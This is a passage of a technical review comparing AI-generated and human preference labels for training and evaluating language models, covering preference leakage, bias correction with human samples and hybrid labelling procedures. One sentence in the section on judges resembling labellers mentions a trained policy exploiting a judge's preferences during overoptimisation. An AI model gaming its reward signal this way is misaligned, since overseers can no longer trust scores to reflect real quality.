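Training on AI feedback usually improved win rates by more than ten points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses matched or beat AI feedback for every base model, and the result was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. Models first fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses gained little or nothing from training on its preference labels.

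Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weak model to write the SFT examples and a stronger one to label the pairs. Zephyr has the same mismatch, since GPT-3.5 generated its SFT conversations and GPT-4 labelled its preference data.

In a simulation with 100 possible responses, the teacher's typical response is better than about 80% of them, and the student's is better than about 40%. Preference labels can only reinforce the best responses the student already produces, so the student improves but stays below the teacher. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves it to the teacher's level at once. Preference labels become more useful when the student sometimes produces better responses than the teacher.

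The base model mattered more than which model wrote the responses in the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on its own responses and 68.5% when trained on Llama 7B's. Llama reached 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's.

The experiment included no human labels, so it can't show whether people or models label better. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it easier to judge answers than to write good ones, so their preferences can teach a model more than their examples do. For a language model, however, comparing two long responses can cost more than writing one.

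AI feedback can still help when the labeller is no better than the model being trained, as in Lee and colleagues' test, where the starting model was also the labeller.

### When the judge resembles the labeller

If the model that labelled the training data also judges the result, a high score may only show that the policy learned that model's preferences. In AlpacaFarm, PPO on simulated labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to the simulated judges. When people judged, the same kind of training left the win rate almost unchanged, at 43% compared with 44% before PPO.

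Circular evaluation can also hide overoptimisation. When people both labelled and judged, win rates rose and then fell as training optimised harder for reward. They did not fall when GPT-4 did both jobs. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's more consistent labels, but a judge that shares the labeller's preferences would also be less likely to penalise a policy for exploiting them.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the effect for different kinds of training. In one test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One copy of Mistral 7B imitated GPT-4o's responses and another imitated Gemini's. Both teachers then judged the two students against each other. The leakage score is

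$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_1-\bar{W}_1}{\bar{W}_1}+\frac{W_2-\bar{W}_2}{\bar{W}_2}\right)$$

Here $W_1$ is the win rate that the first student gets from its own teacher, and $\bar{W}_1$ is its average win rate from the two teachers. $W_2$ and $\bar{W}_2$ are the corresponding values for the second student. If each student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the score is 20%.

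| Link between the judge and the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The student imitated the judge's responses | 23.6% |
| The student imitated a model that had itself imitated the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The student imitated another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| The student imitated a model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |
| The student trained with DPO on the judge's preference labels | 5.2% |

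Leakage was much smaller from preference labels, which scored 5.2%, than from imitation, which scored 23.6%. The lower score corresponds to win rates of about 53% from one judge and 47% from the other, and the higher score to about 62% and 38%. Leakage also depends on the models, and there was almost none between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

These results complicate the findings of Sharma and colleagues, who used the same model as labeller and judge and thought this would favour AI feedback. If leakage is larger for imitation, a GPT-4 judge would instead give the bigger advantage to the models that copied GPT-4's responses. Some of imitation's success may therefore come from the judge, and measuring how much would require human judges.

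Li and colleagues found the most leakage on subjective tasks, such as writing, and the least on mathematics. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' responses, so hiding which model wrote each response would not solve the problem. A small classifier told the students apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests the students had learned their teachers' style. In a later test with GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%.

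Correcting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples was the most effective remedy. It reduced the judge's bias, as measured with human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's prompt to warn against bias did not help.

A more direct check is to compare AI and human verdicts on the same responses. Weng and colleagues did this for a policy trained on their rubric rewards. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the original model on 13.3%. People preferred the trained policy on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%. People called many more ties, but when they chose a winner, they chose the trained policy 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI judges. So AI judges don't always exaggerate how strongly comparisons with a winner favor the trained policy, although this was a small check with non-expert annotators.

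### Evidence from newer models

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B on several datasets. They evaluated the models on two tests other than the original RewardBench, because GPT-4 chose some of the answers in RewardBench, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. In one of the two tests, RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the chat responses, but people checked which were correct.

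| Training data | Labellers | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, best subset for each test | People | 82.4% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all subsets | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The datasets with only human labels did better on both tests, but the large lead in the first row depends on choosing a different subset for each test. With all of HelpSteer3-Preference, the lead over INF-ORM-Preference is about two points. The datasets also have different prompts and responses, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

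Reward-model benchmark scores are also a poor guide to which labels train the best policy. Wang and colleagues' multilingual reward model did best on RM-Bench, but it raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, only from 62.4 to 69.8, while the English one raised it to 87.0. The English model's gain may partly reflect style, because it was much more easily swayed by length, and AI judges also tend to favour long answers. Melikidze and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they rebuilt UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than their Qwen labeller, but policies trained on the Skywork scores were much worse.

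*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares trained policies and includes a small test with human judges. The labels came from a probe that reads a language model's activations. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with IPO, the judges preferred the version trained on the probe's labels to one trained on 50,000 of Anthropic's original human labels in 76.2% of pairs. The four judges saw only 250 pairs across six comparisons. If the pairs were split evenly, each comparison had about 42, which gives the 76.2% figure a margin of error of about 13 points. The result suggests that machine-made labels can beat noisy human ones, but reading a model's activations with a probe is different from asking the model for its verdict.

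No published experiment appears to have repeated Lee and colleagues' design with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. An April 2026 review by Liu, Shi and Sun still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback. Current AI labellers are far stronger than PaLM 2, which should improve their labels. But current policies are stronger too, and their mistakes are harder for any labeller to spot.

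### Results by kind of task

| Kind of task | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Style, clarity and general helpfulness | Level in Lee and colleagues' experiment, human labels ahead in Dubois and colleagues' | Direct, but from small models |
| Harmlessness | AI labels ahead by 12 points | Direct, but from one experiment with crowd workers' labels |
| Expert fact | Unknown | Indirect |
| Values | Unknown | Indirect |

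The evidence for using AI labels is strongest for everyday writing and conversation, where people judged the trained policies directly. AI judges are also most likely to favour models related to them on these tasks, so results based only on an AI judge are least reliable here.

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no evidence on how well AI labellers do compared with specialists on questions that need expertise. They took it as a sign that expert labels remained valuable that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists. This hiring is weak evidence about preference labels, because companies also need specialists to write examples and tests.

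*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of research hypotheses that scientists had rated. The judges' verdicts changed significantly when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which one was worse rather than better. This is a reason for caution, but the test didn't compare policies trained on the two kinds of label. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, although their experiments did not cover those fields.

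*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that if people have no settled view on a question about values, even high agreement between their answers and an AI judge's doesn't validate the judge. Both may be reacting to the same wording. Developers can test for this by rephrasing the question and checking whether the people and the judge change their answers together.

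## Dividing the labelling between people and models

A team can collect a few human labels and many AI labels, then use the human labels to find and correct the AI labeller's mistakes.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer its new policy to its old one, and a human label costs ten times as much as an AI label. The same money then buys 400 human labels or 4,000 AI labels. If the two policies are about equally good, the standard error of a win rate based on $n$ labels is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is 2.5 percentage points for the human labels and 0.8 for the AI labels. If the human labels are unbiased and the AI labels have a bias of $b$ points, the AI labels give the smaller typical error only when

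$$\sqrt{b^2 + 0.8^2} < 2.5$$

The bias must therefore be below about 2.4 points. Buying 40,000 AI labels would raise this limit only to 2.5.

Real biases can be much larger. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges with votes from Chatbot Arena. Voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Qwen3-235B 45.1% of the time. The judges' estimated error rates imply that GPT-5.2 would pick Claude Opus 4 about 56% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 62%. Those error rates come from only about 50 votes, so the figures are rough. But in 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% confidence intervals from either judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate for this pair.

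A biased AI labeller can still estimate a group's preference on a single item more accurately than one annotator can. Suppose 75% of a group would choose response A. One person's vote gives an estimate of either 100% or 0%, so its typical error is 43 points. An AI estimate of 55% is off by 20 points, about the typical error of an average of five people's votes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that one AI estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as three to five human labels. However, errors that the AI labeller repeats do not cancel out across thousands of items the way annotators' random errors do.

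### Correcting the bias with a human sample

To measure the bias, people label a random sample of the pairs that the AI labeller has judged. The team then subtracts the average difference between the two sets of labels from the AI result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = A_{\text{rest}} - \big(A_{\text{sample}} - H_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{sample}}$ and $H_{\text{sample}}$ are the new policy's win rates according to the AI labeller and to people on the pairs that both have judged. $A_{\text{rest}}$ is its win rate on the pairs that only the AI labeller has judged. Suppose $A_{\text{rest}}$ is 58%, $A_{\text{sample}}$ is 59% and $H_{\text{sample}}$ is 53%. The AI labeller's estimated bias is 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 52%.

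The estimate of the bias has its own random error. If people and the AI labeller disagree on a quarter of 400 sampled pairs, its standard error is about 2.5 points, so the correction is no more precise than using the 400 human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, gives the AI labels less weight when they are poor predictors of the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

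$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

People label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of the $N$ pairs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI labels. If the human and AI labels are each split evenly between the policies, 75% agreement gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.25 and 85% agreement gives 0.49. With human labels on 400 of 4,000 pairs, an estimate that combines human and AI labels is as precise as one from 516 human labels alone at 75% agreement, and 716 at 85%.

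But the AI labels also cost money. For a total budget equal to the price of 400 human labels, the table shows how many human labels the best split under this formula is equivalent to.

| Agreement between AI and human labels | AI label costs a tenth as much | AI label costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 400 (buying only human labels) | 477 |
| 85% | 457 | 651 |
| 90% | 550 | 865 |

When mixing human and AI labels helps, the best split spends 70% to 95% of the budget on human labels. This applies to estimating a win rate, where a few hundred good labels help a lot. Training a reward model takes many more examples, so cheap labels are more useful there.

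Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, at which the AI labels make each human label count as about 1.5, and advises against using an AI judge below 0.2. In the Arena test, the judges reached about 0.2 at best. The correction removed the bias, but the AI labels did not make the estimate more precise. The corrected 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while the small human samples alone should give intervals of about 23 to 26 points.

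The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected AI scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. A consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small bias can look like a real effect.

One of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, shows how a bias can also hide an improvement. A student adds style rules to a feedback tool, making its writing shorter and better. An AI judge gives 60 outputs from each version scores out of 25, and the new version scores just 0.08 points lower. The judge agrees closely with the student's ratings (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it favours longer writing. Correcting the estimate with the student's labels for 15 items from each version puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval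 from 0.53 to 2.32.

A correction for a judge's errors on one model's answers may be wrong for another model's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much more often a judge accepted correct answers than incorrect ones. On biology questions, the gap for Mistral Large as judge was 38 percentage points for answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 9 points for answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used one model's correction for both models, one comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. Training changes the policy, so a team that compares versions from before and after training needs human labels on answers from both.

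### Correcting the labels during training

Adding human-labelled pairs to a large AI-labelled dataset does not remove its bias. If 1,000 human-labelled pairs join 50,000 AI-labelled ones, they account for only 2% of the training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead apply the same kind of correction to the DPO loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\text{AI label}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\text{AI label}_j)-\ell(\text{human label}_j)\big]$$

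The first sum covers the $N$ AI-labelled pairs, and the second covers the $n$ human-labelled pairs, which the AI labeller also judges. Where the two labels agree, the terms in brackets cancel. Suppose they disagree on a pair, and the policy gives the AI labeller's choice a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 with the AI label and 1.31 with the human label, so the bracket is −1 and subtracting it increases the total loss. Training can reduce this loss by moving the policy towards the person's choice. The weight $w_j$ adjusts for human-labelled responses that came from a different model.

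In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, this method worked better than simply mixing the labels and almost as well as training on all the available clean labels. But some of the tests used another model in place of people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, with the largest gains where the AI labels differed most from human preferences.

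A full correction has a cost when human labels are scarce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that random error in the human sample usually sets a floor that no number of AI labels can lower. Their method accepts some bias in return for less random error. With unlimited AI labels, the best share of the bias to correct is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the AI labels' bias, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S/n$ is the squared random error that a full correction would leave. Frankel and colleagues apply this formula to each training update, but the win-rate example shows how it works. With 400 human labels and 75% agreement, a full correction leaves a random error of about 2.2 points. If the bias is 1 point, correcting only 18% of it is best and gives a typical error of 0.9 points. If the bias is 6 points, correcting 88% of it is best and gives a typical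 error of 2.0 points.

In practice the team has to estimate the bias from the same small human sample, so it can mistake a large bias for a small one. The largest models in the experiments had 3 billion parameters. One of the main tests used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so that test is weak evidence about how well the method recovers human preferences.

### Choosing which items people label

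A random sample is right for measuring bias, but the rest of the human labels can go where they help most. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed a method for finding those items, which Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes. They built MultiPref for this purpose, with GPT-4 labels as well as human ones for each pair. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They created many versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of human and GPT-4 labels.
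2. They trained a reward model on each version and measured its score on RewardBench.
3. They fitted a quadratic regression that predicts this score from the kinds of items that people labelled, such as the number with long prompts or with very similar responses.
4. They used the regression to predict the scores of new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and chose the mixture with the highest prediction.

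Because the method evaluates the dataset as a whole and uses a quadratic form, it can capture diminishing or even negative returns from human labels on one kind of item. For example, the thousandth human label on coding prompts may add less than the first.

A reward model trained on a mixture with about 37% human labels scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on the fully human-labelled MultiPref. The results were similar on HelpSteer2, AlpacaFarm and a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns and on moderately complex requests with several goals or constraints. Miranda suggests that simple items don't need a person, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model.

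RewardBench was a favourable test for this method, because GPT-4 helped decide some of its correct answers and also supplied the AI labels. Building the regression required human labels on all of MultiPref, so it saves a team labelling only if the same patterns hold for the team's own prompts. GPT-4 was the only AI labeller, and a stronger model would probably need human labels on fewer items, or on different ones.

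A simpler rule is to send people the items the AI labeller is least confident about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Raters had to mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those runs that gave the most common verdict.

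| Who rated the sentences | All 1,918 | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 15% of sentences where the AI was unsure. Routing these sentences to people helped because the AI's confidence score was well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less on them than the AI's did. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on a new dataset. Preferences are harder to route than facts, because low confidence may mean that people disagree.

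### Skywork-Reward-V2

The Chinese company Skywork AI used human labels to guide AI labellers instead of dividing the items between people and models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked 40 million preference pairs from public datasets in two stages. Many of the pairs already had AI labels of uncertain quality.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. A language model first described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and how to judge it. Annotators corrected these descriptions for a small set of pairs and labelled the pairs themselves. The team called these labels "gold" and those from AI labellers "silver". Each round then went as follows:

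1. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, the team searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. If the reward model had chosen the wrong response, they took eight. If it had given the right response a probability $p$ above 0.5, they took 8(1 − $p$), rounded up. A probability of 0.6 led to four similar pairs, and 0.9 led to one.
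3. Several AI labellers judged the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. The team combined repeated verdicts from each model and then combined the models.

The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's original label, the team did not relabel the pair. Otherwise, AI labellers judged it using gold examples, as before. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair only if this model and either the AI labellers or the best reward model agreed with the original label. This left 26 million pairs.

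The best reward model trained on these pairs, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In tests on an early version of the dataset, checking the pairs mattered more than their quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the discarded pairs and adding them back raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6.

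Liu and colleagues tested the first round separately to find out which part of the process helped. Filtering the new pairs with AI labellers alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the starting model's score. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the AI labellers' prompts added 0.9 points. A second test compared three ways for people to label.

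| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement may not be real, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that difference to explain.

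These results don't show that people label better than AI. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code. They could also consult leading AI assistants, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The best "human" labels therefore came from people working with AI, and labels from people without help barely improved the reward model. Liu and colleagues also suggest that weak AI labellers may explain the gain of only 0.1. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with current ones. The team could not test all eight rounds separately, so the value of human labels in later rounds is unknown.

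### What kind of AI help annotators need

Annotators who see an AI labeller's verdict may simply accept it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a project on historical documents, cites evidence that AI suggestions moved annotators' answers towards the suggestion and made annotators more confident but no faster. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which AI labels reduced people's accuracy when the model was wrong.

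Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping human raters with the sentences their AI rater was unsure about. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI's own verdict was correct, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at around 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

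When raters had the evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. A team should therefore keep testing AI help against unaided work as its annotators improve.

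Another safeguard, which *PrivacyAlign* also used, is to show AI output only after annotators have recorded their own answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled speakers' attributes in several languages, did this and reports that the model sometimes caught examples that annotators had missed. *Double Triangle Annotation* instead shows people two conflicting AI outputs, so that they have no single suggestion to accept. Jain and colleagues similarly showed raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which prevented over-reliance but did not make the raters more accurate.

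AI-assisted labels are also a poor standard for auditing an AI labeller. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes the problem in medical imaging. If the reference labels share the AI's mistakes, an annotator who copies a mistake counts as right and one who corrects it counts as wrong. The AI's help then looks more useful than it is, and over-reliance doesn't show up in the results. A team can use assisted labels for training, but the people who label its audit sample should not see the AI's verdicts.

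### A procedure for a team

A team that has 50,000 pairs to label and can't afford human labels for all of them can begin with a pilot, in which at least three people and the AI labeller independently judge the same 50 to 100 pairs. *Modernizing Ground Truth* recommends a test of this size to see whether the AI matches the group's consensus at least as well as an individual annotator does. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is precise enough to reject a poor labeller but not to choose between two good ones. If the annotators disagree widely, the team should clarify the guidelines before it pays for more labels. The team should also improve the AI labeller's prompt during the pilot, since Arawjo warns that adjusting it on the audit sample would make the labeller look better than it is.

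The team should draw the audit sample at random from all 50,000 pairs, because checking only uncertain pairs would miss the AI labeller's confident mistakes. It can then measure how much more often the AI labeller chooses the longer response than people do on the same pairs, and do the same for refusals and the other biases described earlier. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each group the team wants to compare, but 30 pairs can reveal only very large biases. If people and the AI labeller disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error for a bias is about 18 percentage points with 30 pairs, 5 with 400 and 2.5 with 1,600.

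To set the routing rule, the team can have two people label each audited pair and group the pairs by the AI labeller's confidence. If the two people in a group agree with each other clearly more often than the AI agrees with either of them, people are probably adding something, so new pairs in that group should go to people. If this is true only for the least confident 15%, people label 7,500 of the 50,000 pairs. Pairs on which the AI's choice changes with the order of the responses should also go to people. The team should then test the rule on audited pairs not used to choose the threshold. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), on labelling for an online shop, recommends starting with a fixed budget for human review and adjusting the rule as accuracy figures come in.

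The team also needs to know when to stop checking a label. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) shows why repeated approval can mislead. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve right labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. Two independent approvals raise the chance to 90%. But if the chosen response is longer and the reviewers all favour length, they may approve the label 80% of the time whether or not it is right. Any number of approvals would then leave the chance at 70%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes the same weakness in large panels of AI judges.

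When reviewers may share a bias, Yang and colleagues' method can ask for a fresh label, send the pair to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. The full method plans several steps ahead, which reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by about 10% compared with planning one step at a time. A team could use a simpler version that accepts a label when two people agree without seeing each other's answers, asks a third if they disagree, and then keeps the split as a soft label instead of paying for more votes.

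The team can buy human labels in batches and retrain the reward model after each one. It stops when both new batches no longer improve accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled pairs and the audit is precise enough to detect the smallest bias that would change a decision. The team needs a new audit sample if the AI labeller or its prompt changes, or if the policy changes substantially, because the old audit measured errors from a different judge or on different responses.
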